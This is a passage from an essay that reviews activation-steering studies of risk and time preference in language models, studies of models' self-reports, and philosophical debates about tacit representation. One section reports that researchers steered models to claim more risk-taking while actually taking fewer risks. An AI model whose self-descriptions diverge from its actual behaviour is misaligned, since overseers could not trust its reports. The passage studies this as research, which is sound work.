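In a separate prompt, the researchers asked the model how much each gamble appealed to it and recorded its activations. They then used regression to predict the scores from the activations. The regression gives one coefficient for each coordinate of the hidden state, and they used the list of coefficients as their steering vector.

They tested the vector on four choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000. Adding the vector made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. The vector also changed how the model rated the riskiness of 150 real-world activities. When the vector was added at high strength, the model called stealing an additional cable-television connection "a slightly more minor offense" than some other types of theft. A vector made from single words about risk and safety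 had little effect on the choices.

The regression could work only because the appeal of a gamble is a latent variable that differs from one gamble to the next. A risk attitude is a constant in how the model computes that appeal. Changing the appeal can change behaviour without revealing the attitude. For example, the square-root agent has a value unit that reads 25 for an even chance of 100. If a researcher adds 30 to this reading, the agent will prefer the gamble to a sure 50. It now takes more risks, but its attitude is still in the curve that converts amounts into utilities.

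The experiment shows that Gemma has a direction in its activations that affects risky choices, and that its effects extend well beyond the gambles used to find it. To show that the model stores its ordinary attitude there, researchers would have to find that cautious and bold versions of it differ by a constant amount along that direction. The direction also doesn't seem to be unique. When Zhu and colleagues measured preferences by asking for certainty equivalents instead, they got a second vector that also worked. The two vectors had a correlation of 0.64 in layer 41 but −0.63 in layer 1, although both were supposed to capture the same preferences.

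### Patience as a direction

Two studies from 2026 did similar work on time preference. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, recorded Qwen3-32B's activations on short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions and used the difference between the two averages as their vector. They then asked the model for advice on choices between money now and more money later, which they had not used to make the vector.

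On average, over delays from an hour to ten years, the unsteered model recommended waiting only if the later reward was at least 2.67 times as large as the immediate one. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and equally strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random vectors of the same length had smaller effects with no consistent direction. Mráz and Shenk caution that the long-term answers also tended to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention, so the vector may represent more than patience.

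As with risk, being able to raise or lower a model's patience doesn't show that its usual patience is a constant along the same direction. The model may not have a usual patience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studied the smaller Qwen3-4B. On a standard questionnaire, language models discounted delayed rewards much less than people do, with a discount rate below 0.005 against about 0.013. The usual formula divides a reward by one plus the rate times the delay in days, so $100 in 100 days is worth at least $67 at the lower rate and about $43 at the higher one.

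The researchers also gave Qwen3-4B a deadline that only one of the options, $20,000 in six months, could meet. The model still chose a larger payment due in ten years about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. A single discount rate would describe such a model badly, and searching for where the model encodes one would wrongly assume that it has one.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read the model's preference best from layer 26, but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. At its strongest, steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4.

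### Why steering sometimes fails

If pushing a model's activations along a direction doesn't change its behaviour, the attitude may not be there, or the researcher may have found the wrong direction. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, ran into this problem with Gemma 3 4B. People tend to take more risks after a paper loss than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in layer 18 that distinguished settled outcomes from paper ones, even in prompts they had not used to find it. They then pushed along it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The average wager rose by about 12 francs when they pushed one way and by 7 to 15 francs, depending on the strength of the push, when they pushed the other way. The median change was zero throughout.

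The information could be read from the activations but apparently did not affect the wager. However, Walsh and Barkett also tested a closely related direction, calculated from all their prompt pairs instead of only the training ones, and it barely changed the model's answers when they asked it directly whether an outcome was settled or on paper. So the vector they used for the wagers may simply have been a poor way to steer the model.

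Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined what makes a good steering vector by testing 36 behaviours of Llama 2-7B-Chat. His vectors, like those of Mráz and Shenk, were averages of the differences between activations on contrasting answers. Even when steering had the intended effect on average, it moved some answers the wrong way. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. If two differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), which points 45 degrees away from both. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts produced distinctly different vectors for the same behaviour, with similar overall success.

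Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to six models and 38 datasets in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They divided the squared distance between the average activations for wanted and unwanted answers by the sum of the two groups' variances. If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2 = 2. If each variance is 8, the ratio is 4/16 = 0.25. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly a vector could steer the model.

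Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations that contained a known direction among many irrelevant ones. In these activations, the ratio closely followed how well the calculated vector matched the known direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). Weak steering may therefore often mean that the researcher has estimated the direction badly. Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that their results are correlations and that a third factor could explain them. Even so, a failed attempt to steer a model's risk attitude is weak evidence that no activation carries it, particularly if the two groups of activations overlap a lot.

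### Models that state their preferences as numbers

Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report something more exact than whether they like risk, a question with only two answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary decision-makers, each of whom faced one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. The options differed in five attributes. For each decision-maker, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, and the decision-maker chose the option with the higher weighted sum.

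Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for natural light and −40 for size, leaving aside the other three attributes. A flat that scores 0.8 on light and 0.5 on size is worth 48 − 20 = 28 to him. One that scores 0.4 on light and 0.1 on size is worth 24 − 4 = 20, so he chooses the first. The models were given 50 such choices for each character but never the weights.

The researchers used the models' choices between new options to estimate the weights the models had learned. These estimates correlated with the weights the researchers had drawn at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute on a character's behalf. The models' reports correlated with the weights they actually used at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01,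 so general knowledge about flats and their buyers can't explain the result.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to give correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, where the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

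A single constant offset couldn't produce this behaviour, because the model needs different weights for Macbeth than for someone choosing a refrigerator. The name and the type of decision are in the prompt, so they can produce different activations for each character. Those activations may include the five weights, or they may only identify the character, with later connections using the character's identity to produce both choices and reports. Plunkett and colleagues measured only the models' answers, which can't distinguish between these possibilities.

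### Does the model represent its attitude?

These results could mean that a fine-tuned model has an internal state that represents its attitude, and that it uses this state both to choose and to describe itself. They could also mean that the training adds something that happens to push choices and self-descriptions in the same direction, while the model has no access to why it chooses as it does. Plunkett and colleagues do not decide between these readings. They allow that training on choices may have disposed the models to report the right weights without introspection.

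The second reading needs few assumptions to explain the risk task. A vector that makes cautious words more likely will tend to produce the answer "safety" when the question is "risk or safety?". Adding 2 to the log odds of "safety" raises its probability from 50% to 88%. The numerical reports are harder to explain this way, because the push would have to be right for hundreds of attributes. Still, a learned association between Macbeth and bright flats could influence both what the model chooses for him and what it says he values.

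In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same directions control what a model does and what it reports. They steered four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion weights, none of which they had fine-tuned on risky choices. To measure behaviour, they recorded how many cards a model would turn over in one task and how far it would inflate a balloon in another, each for a growing reward that it might lose. Two questionnaires measured self-report. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the mean effect of random directions.

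Directions derived from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none of 40. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests, with a median effect of 42 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 on self-report. They kept only 7% of their strength in the other behavioural task, which suggests that they capture how to play a particular game more than a general attitude to risk.

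Directly instructing a model to take or avoid risks in a given task seemed to yield activation directions that affected both behaviour and self-report. But only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained after Kocielnik and colleagues removed simple cues, such as a tendency to pick larger numbers. By combining a direction for behaviour with one for self-report, they could make a model report more risk-taking while it took fewer risks, or the reverse. Across the four models, 69% to 89% of these attempts succeeded.

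This finding counts against the first reading for models in their ordinary state. If one internal attitude controlled both choices and self-descriptions, it should not be so easy to make them diverge. But the finding is compatible with a single vector that changes both. Suppose choices depend on the first coordinate of an activation and self-descriptions on the second. Adding the vector (3, 4) then shifts both, even though separate processes produce them.

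That picture makes Betley and colleagues' results puzzling. Their training rewarded only choices, and changing the second coordinate would not have improved the choices. The models' self-descriptions changed anyway, which suggests that choices and self-descriptions in fine-tuned models depend at least partly on the same activity. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may strengthen a connection that is weak beforehand. The difference may also come from the methods, since Kocielnik and colleagues derived the directions for a model's own choices from one game, while Betley and colleagues' fine-tuning covered many kinds of scenario.

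One could test this by removing the part of a fine-tuned model's offset that affects its choices. If the model then chose normally but still called itself a risk-taker, its choices and self-descriptions would have separate causes. If it also stopped calling itself a risk-taker, they would share a cause.

Even a shared cause could be a general idea of risk that affects whatever the model writes about, rather than a representation of the model's own attitude. Zhu and colleagues' vector changed both the model's choices and its judgements of how risky other people's activities are. If the offset in a fine-tuned model did the same, the change in the model's self-description would be one example of a broader change in how it describes the world.

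## If no unit encodes the parameter, does the system still represent it?

In a 1977 review of Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett repeated the description a chess program's designer gave him of a rival program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett pointed out that nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes the passage as a widely cited objection to Fodor's theory that a person who believes something has a mental symbol with that meaning.

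The leaky unit is much like the chess program. Its activation stands for the value of a slot machine, and a psychologist can predict its choices from a learning rate of 0.2 that no unit encodes. It may still represent the rate in some looser sense. Philosophers disagree about this, and their disagreement is partly about how to use the word "represent". But some of the distinctions they draw predict differences in behaviour.

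### Information without a symbol

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) asks how a chess program could contain information about its queen if no symbol carries it. He first sets aside an answer he finds boring, which is that the program may have a rule telling the system to adopt, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances usually arise early in the game, the running system will create the goal of deploying its queen, although the rule never mentions queens. Cummins is concerned with which representations exist while the system runs. The same caution applies to networks, because the weights and biases of a gated network may not include 0.2 even though a bias of −1.386 gives a gate an activity of 0.2 on every trial.

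Cummins then supposes that the system never creates such a goal. The information may then be "control-implicit", meaning that it lies in the order in which the system does things. He imagines a program that diagnoses circuit faults and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. If it has reached the instruction to check the capacitors, the power supply must have passed. The system has this information even if nothing in its memory records it.

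A chess program could bring its queen out early for a related reason. Suppose it considers its pieces from least to most valuable, moving on to the next only when it finds no acceptable move with the current one. Its designers wrote the scoring of moves mainly for the middle game, so aggressive moves score highly. Such moves are hard to make in the opening, so the program rejects the moves of its lesser pieces and reaches the queen much too soon.

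Unlike the state of the power supply, a fixed learning rate isn't control-implicit. The learner reaches its update step on every trial, so reaching it shows only that an outcome has arrived. By contrast, suppose an agent switched to a faster update procedure after a series of large errors. While it ran that procedure, it would have the information that the odds had probably changed. A fixed rate can still result from the structure of a procedure, as the early queen does. Consider a learner that stores five past outcomes, estimates the machine's value as their average, and overwrites one of the five at random after each play. If it has stored three wins and two losses, its estimate is 0.6. A payout raises the estimate to 0.8 if it replaces a loss and leaves it at 0.6 if it replaces a win. The average result is 0.68, which is what the delta rule gives with a rate of 0.2. This learner never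 computes a prediction error, and its rate is one over the number of outcomes it can store.

Information can also be "domain-implicit", meaning that it depends on the environment as much as on the program. Cummins's example is a set of directions to his house made up only of left and right turns and numbers of intersections and houses. The directions contain no statement of where he lives, and nobody could work it out without following them on the ground or on a detailed map. Yet a person who followed them and ended up at the bus depot could fairly complain of having received wrong information. In chess, a program's poor tactics for controlling the centre might allow good opponents to draw its queen out, because only the queen can then protect the knights. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out is really the opponent's goal, even though the flaw is in the program.

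The learner that moves its estimate all the way to each outcome it sees, but sees only one outcome in five, has a domain-implicit rate. If it moves to a setting where it sees half the outcomes, its average rate becomes 0.5, although nothing inside it has changed. Risk aversion can be domain-implicit too, as in the plain delta-rule learner that stops sampling a risky machine after one loss. Cummins thinks it is misleading to say that the system "thinks" anything about the matter in a case like this.

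### Executing a rule and knowing it

Most fixed learning rates are neither of these. The leaky unit, for instance, would learn at 0.2 in any environment. Cummins treats such cases by distinguishing between representing a rule and executing it.

Cummins illustrates this with an imaginary program for repairing appliances. A novice may believe that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and infer from this that the plug is worth checking. An expert just checks the plug when the appliance doesn't start. A system can have the expert's rule as an entry in memory that it can look up, or as an instruction in the program it executes. In the second case, he argues, the system has a disposition to behave in a certain way but does not know the rule. It represents the rule only in the "degenerate" sense in which a rubber band represents the rule that it should stretch when pulled.

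He holds that knowledge or belief requires a representation in the system that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and that evidence can count for or against. He presents these as the main necessary conditions and doesn't claim that they are sufficient. A chess program's record of the pieces' positions can meet them if the program learns, but an instruction to bring the queen out early does not, even if it is written explicitly in the program text.

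By these criteria, the leaky unit implements a learning rate without representing it. Its value estimate comes closer to meeting them because outcomes change the estimate and choices depend on it, although choosing the higher of two numbers may not count as reasoning.

The gate with a fixed bias encodes the rate in its activity, but the network uses that rate only to scale the update, and no outcome can change the rate. So a unit can encode a parameter that the system doesn't know in Cummins's sense.

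To know its learning rate, a learner would have to be able to use the rate as a premise and revise its estimate of the rate when its predictions fail. Suppose a learner with a rate of 0.2 values machine A at 0.6 and machine B at 0.4, and has to predict how many losses in a row on A would make it prefer B. Using the rate as a premise, it would multiply 0.6 by 0.8 twice, get 0.384, and answer "two". If it kept switching sooner than it had predicted, it would have to correct its figure for the rate.

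A right answer wouldn't prove that the agent had done this calculation. It could also feed imaginary losses into its own update mechanism and see when its preference changed, which requires no figure for the rate. Likewise, someone can find out where Cummins lives by following his directions on a map, without being told the address. The numerical self-reports of fine-tuned language models raise a similar difficulty, because a correct report doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

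### Who reads the weights?

On an ordinary computer, a chess program is a file that contains its instructions as strings of symbols. This seems to contradict the claim that the program doesn't represent its own instructions. Cummins replies that the symbols are representations to the interpreter, the software that reads the file and carries it out, but not to the resulting chess player. If an engineer built the chess player directly into circuits, the circuits would embody the program without any part of the machine representing it, and the machine would play exactly the same chess.

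When a computer simulates the leaky unit, its memory contains the weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the software reads them and multiplies by them. The weights are therefore representations for the software. During training, the optimiser also reads them and adjusts them in response to errors, so for the optimiser they are representations that evidence can revise. The network itself has no access to any of this. If an engineer built the same unit from electrical components whose resistance did the multiplying, nothing would read the weights. Nothing is known to read the strength of a synapse either, apart from the processes that change it.

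Finding 0.2 in a file of weights thus shows only what the simulation software represents. Often the file doesn't show even that, because the rate isn't in it. The two-unit network learns at a rate of 0.2, but its weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the software can run the network without ever computing the rate.

Dennett's definition of explicit representation gives a similar result. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes the definition as requiring a physically structured object in the right place in the system, an interpretation for it, and a mechanism for reading it. Chandler notes a widespread concern to exclude connection weights from the definition, because the network can't reason with whatever information they hold. He also mentions David Kirsh's stricter view that information is explicit only if the system can get at it within a fixed time. On that view, a rate that someone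 could recover only from the spread of hundreds of estimates would be inexplicit.

### The steam governor

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the Watt governor, a device without symbols, to challenge the idea that intelligent control requires representations. The governor keeps a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle from which two hinged arms hang, each with a heavy ball at its end. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing up and out, and a linkage closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

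Van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary computer that would do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. The governor takes none of these steps. He denied that even the angle of its arms represents the engine's speed. Many things correlate without one representing the other, and he thought one could explain the whole device without treating the angle as a representation. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed and the valve responds to the angle.

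If encoding in the full sense is enough for representation, Bechtel is right about the angle. For arms of length L on a spindle turning at ω radians per second, the balance of forces gives

cos θ = g / (Lω²)

where θ is the angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Arms 30 cm long settle at 45 degrees when the spindle makes 65 turns a minute, and at 60 degrees when it makes 77. (Below about 55 turns they hang straight down, so the angle carries no information about how slow the engine is.)

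The position of the arms doesn't show which speed the engine is built to keep. Suppose the valve admits just enough steam for the engine's load when the arms are at 45 degrees. The engine will settle at 65 turns a minute with 30 cm arms, and at 56 with 40 cm arms and the same linkage, but the arms will be at 45 degrees in both cases. The desired speed depends on the length of the arms and the shape of the linkage, neither of which changes while the engine runs. In van Gelder's imaginary computer, by contrast, the desired speed is a stored number that the computer compares with the actual speed.

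So even someone who accepts Bechtel's reply has no reason to think that the governor represents its target speed. The arm angle corresponds to a learner's value estimate, and the target speed to its learning rate. The target is also an approximation, as fitted parameters often are. A heavier load needs a wider valve opening and therefore lower arms. If the arms have to be at 40 degrees, the first engine will settle at 62 turns a minute instead of 65.

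*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) redescribes the governor in terms of active inference, a theory that explains perception and action as ways of reducing prediction errors. Such a mathematical description can be correct even if no part of the engine makes a prediction. It therefore gives no reason to look for a prediction among the engine's parts, just as a good fit of the delta rule gives no reason to look for a unit that encodes the learning rate.

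### What a fixed rate could be about

Dennett accepts that a system can represent something without a symbol for it, and calls this tacit representation. His main example is a pocket calculator, which adds 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic because its circuits work in a way that conforms to the rules. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, defines a tacit representation as whatever gives a system a certain disposition. A calculator that looked up sums in a table would be using explicit representations instead.

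Spitzer defends the idea using criteria from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who holds that a representation must carry information about something and have the function of doing so. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't have that function, so it doesn't represent fire. She argues that the calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic and that their designers gave them that function. Her argument relies on an everyday notion of information, under which anyone who knows how to do something has information about how to do it. A critic could reject that step, since saying that the calculator has this "information" may mean only that it can do arithmetic.

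For a learning rate, it is possible to be more definite about what the information might be, since the best rate depends on volatility. Suppose a machine's average payout drifts by a random amount with variance Q on each trial, and single payouts vary around that average with variance R. If both are normally distributed, the best constant learning rate a satisfies

a² / (1 − a) = Q / R

A learning rate of 0.2 is best if Q, the variance of the drift in payouts, is a twentieth of R, the variance of their noise. A rate of 0.5 is best if Q is half of R. If training reliably gives networks the rate that suits their environment, a trained network's rate carries information about that environment. By Dretske's criteria, the rate might then represent how quickly payouts drift relative to their noise. That is different from the network representing its own learning rate.

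Chandler reaches a similar position by another route. On his account, an organism tacitly believes that certain circumstances hold if one of its traits can perform its function only in those circumstances, and the organism has no mechanism for using the trait only when they hold. If it has such a mechanism, he counts the belief as explicit. A network with a trained, fixed rate of 0.2 would tacitly believe that drift is about a twentieth of noise. An agent that detected volatility and set its rate accordingly would have an explicit belief about it. A rate that an engineer picked arbitrarily would express no belief of this kind, because it would have no function that depends on the drift.

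Chandler extends the account to desires and suggests that the chess program tacitly wants its queen out early, because early deployment is a function of its behaviour. The example fits this reasoning badly. In the version he borrows from Cummins, early deployment is a side effect of a scoring rule that the designers wrote for other purposes, and a side effect is not a function. Requiring a function also separates two kinds of cautious agent. Delétang and colleagues trained agents with a risk setting that made disappointments count for more, and caution was arguably the purpose of that training. The learner that avoids a risky machine because it stopped sampling too soon would not tacitly desire safety, since its caution has no such function.

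Even if the parameter has a function, its content remains vague. A rate of 0.2 could be about the ratio of drift to noise, or about the time in which old outcomes lose half their relevance. Philosophers discuss the same problem with frogs. A frog's visual system responds to flies, but natural selection would have favoured the same response whether its content was "fly" or "small dark thing". In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Dennett accepts this vagueness, holding that content depends on function and that there is no deeper fact about what the frog's state means. Fodor considers the vagueness an objection to every theory that bases content on function.

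### Fodor and Ramsey against tacit representation

Fodor is stricter about beliefs than about rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he grants that people believe many things they have never considered, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. But he holds that such a belief plays no part in anyone's thinking until the question comes up, and that an explicit representation must be present whenever the content of a mental state causes something. His slogan is "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

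Fodor distinguishes between representations and the rules by which a system manipulates them, so a fixed learning rate can affect behaviour without needing a symbol. A person who draws a logical conclusion needs representations of the premises but doesn't have to represent the rule of inference. A rule must be explicit only when the system consults it and consulting it has an effect. The chess program never consults a rule about its queen, and the leaky unit never consults its rate. In Fodor's terms, V and the outcome are candidates for representations, and the rate belongs to the rule that combines them.

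Dennett and Fodor can therefore agree on every detail of how the leaky unit works and still disagree about what ascribing a belief to such a system achieves. Dennett (1988) writes in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* that Fodor wants beliefs to be real states that have definite contents and cause behaviour. According to Chandler, Fodor compares loose ascriptions of belief to the everyday use of "water" for all sorts of impure liquids, which is convenient even though H₂O is what quenches thirst.

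Fodor also needs a reason to deny that planets know Kepler's laws, which describe their orbits. His reason is that no state of a planet represents the laws and thereby causes its motion. Defenders of tacit representation need a different reason. Chandler's is that a planet's motion has no function. Dretske's is that tacit beliefs must connect states that do represent something, and a planet has no such states. His example of a tacit belief comes from a rat that has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. The rat has internal states for the light and for its hunger, but none for the fact that pressing brings food, which Dretske says it believes tacitly. A delta-rule learner would meet Dretske's condition, since its learning rate connects an estimate with an outcome, and so might the governor, on Bechtel's reading.

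William Ramsey objected to this idea in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He argued that anyone who calls part of a system a representation must explain how that part functions as a representation within the system. Dispositions don't meet this requirement. A network behaves as it does because of its weights, and an engineer who knows them can explain every choice it makes. Saying that the weights also tacitly represent a policy of learning at 0.2 doesn't explain any more of its choices.

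This seems right as an account of how the leaky unit gets from 0.5 to 0.6. The defenders' best reply concerns a different question, which is why the weight is 0.2 and not 0.5. Chandler draws here on Dretske's distinction between the cause that triggers behaviour and the cause that gave the system its structure. Training produced a small weight because payouts in the training environment drifted slowly. But a critic can accept this history without appealing to representation. Polar bears have thick fur because Arctic winters are cold, and few people would conclude that the fur represents the winters.

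### Where the dispute is about words

Some of these disagreements would remain even if the mechanism were fully understood. Female crickets find males by following their song. A tube in the cricket's body transmits sound best at the frequency of her own species' song, so she doesn't need to compare what she hears with a stored description of the song. Andy Clark doubts that she has anything worth calling an internal representation, while Spitzer counts the same anatomy as a tacit representation of how to find a mate. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that moved around real rooms without a central model of their surroundings. He was "not happy" with describing them as having implicit representations, but Spitzer thinks the description suits them well. Spitzer, Clark and Brooks would all predict the same movements from the crickets and the robots.

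Whether the leaky unit "tacitly represents" its rate depends on the definition of that phrase. People who know the two weights can still disagree about the answer if they define it differently, and no recording or intervention would prove either side wrong.

Whether a system consults a rate or only executes one is a factual question, and an experimenter could look for the consequences. The earlier agent, which values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, predicts that it will switch after two losses. Suppose a unit with an activity of 0.2 sets its learning rate, and an experimenter raises that activity to 0.4. One loss now lowers the value of A to 0.36, below that of B, so the agent switches. If it uses the same unit to make predictions, it will also predict a switch after one loss. If it relies on a separate record of its learning rate, it will keep predicting two losses until it corrects that record.

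An agent that runs imaginary losses through its own update mechanism would also change its prediction to one. Timing might distinguish it from an agent that calculates with the rate, because simulating twenty losses should take longer than simulating two, whereas a formula takes about as long for either. Cummins similarly expected his novice, who has to infer what to do, to be slower than his expert and to make different kinds of mistakes.

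### Pylyshyn's test

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), Zenon Pylyshyn set out a test of whether a property of behaviour comes from what a system represents or from how it is built. He argued that a property belongs to the mind's fixed architecture if beliefs and goals can't change it in a rational way. If they can, he called it cognitively penetrable and took it to depend on what the person knows or wants. Knowing that the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion are equally long doesn't stop one of them from looking longer, so by this test the illusion comes from the architecture.

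One of Pylyshyn's targets was the idea that the mind scans images at a constant rate. In experiments by Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues, people memorised a map and then imagined moving from one place on it to another. They took longer when the places were further apart, as if they were scanning the image at a fixed speed. Pylyshyn thought they were merely imitating what they knew about real journeys. In his own experiments, the effect of distance disappeared when people used the imagined map without having to imagine travelling across it. The apparent scanning speed therefore depended on what people took the task to be, and was not a constant built into the mind.

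(He called the knowledge behind such effects "tacit", meaning that people represent it without being aware of it. That is nearly the opposite of Dennett's usage, in which tacit information has no symbol at all.)

To test whether a learning rate is penetrable, we could tell someone that the odds will now change every ten trials. If they start to learn faster before they have seen any change, the content of the message has altered the rate. Metaplastic synapses also speed up learning in an unstable world, but they respond only to outcomes, so the message would not affect them. A drug that sped up learning would not show that the rate is penetrable, because it would work whatever the person believed.

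A change in risk-taking has to make sense given the new goal. Suppose a cautious agent values a 50% chance of winning 100 at 25. The experimenter tells it that it will win a prize if it ends the round with at least 80. It should now prefer the gamble to a sure 60, which can't win the prize, but still prefer a sure 90 to the gamble. An agent that gambled in both cases would have responded to the instruction, but not rationally. A steering vector that makes a language model bolder might well make it gamble in both cases, because the vector carries no information about the threshold of 80.

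An agent may also follow an instruction without any change in the mechanism that made it cautious. Suppose someone tells the square-root agent to be less cautious, and its value for the 50% gamble rises from 25 to 50. It might have replaced its curved utility function with a straight one, and would then value a 25% chance of 100 at 25. Or it might have kept the curve and started adding 25 to the value of every gamble. It would then value the 25% gamble at 31.25 and choose it over a sure 28. In that case its choices would be penetrable, but the curve could still be part of its architecture.

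The test is uninformative for an agent that can't receive instructions and has no beliefs about its task. Delétang and colleagues' networks receive only their last action and its reward, so their risk attitude counts as architecture by default, as does the target speed of a steam governor. The test also doesn't show whether a unit encodes the parameter. No belief or goal can change the gate with a fixed bias, yet the gate's activity is the learning rate.

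Many people, and many language models, would probably fall between the extremes. An agent that values the 50% gamble at 25 may raise that value only to 40 when told to maximise its average payout. The remaining gap of 10 could come from its architecture, or the agent could have misunderstood the instruction or failed to work out the average. If the experimenter asks for the average payout and the agent answers 50 but still takes a sure 45 over the gamble, an arithmetic mistake is unlikely to explain the gap.
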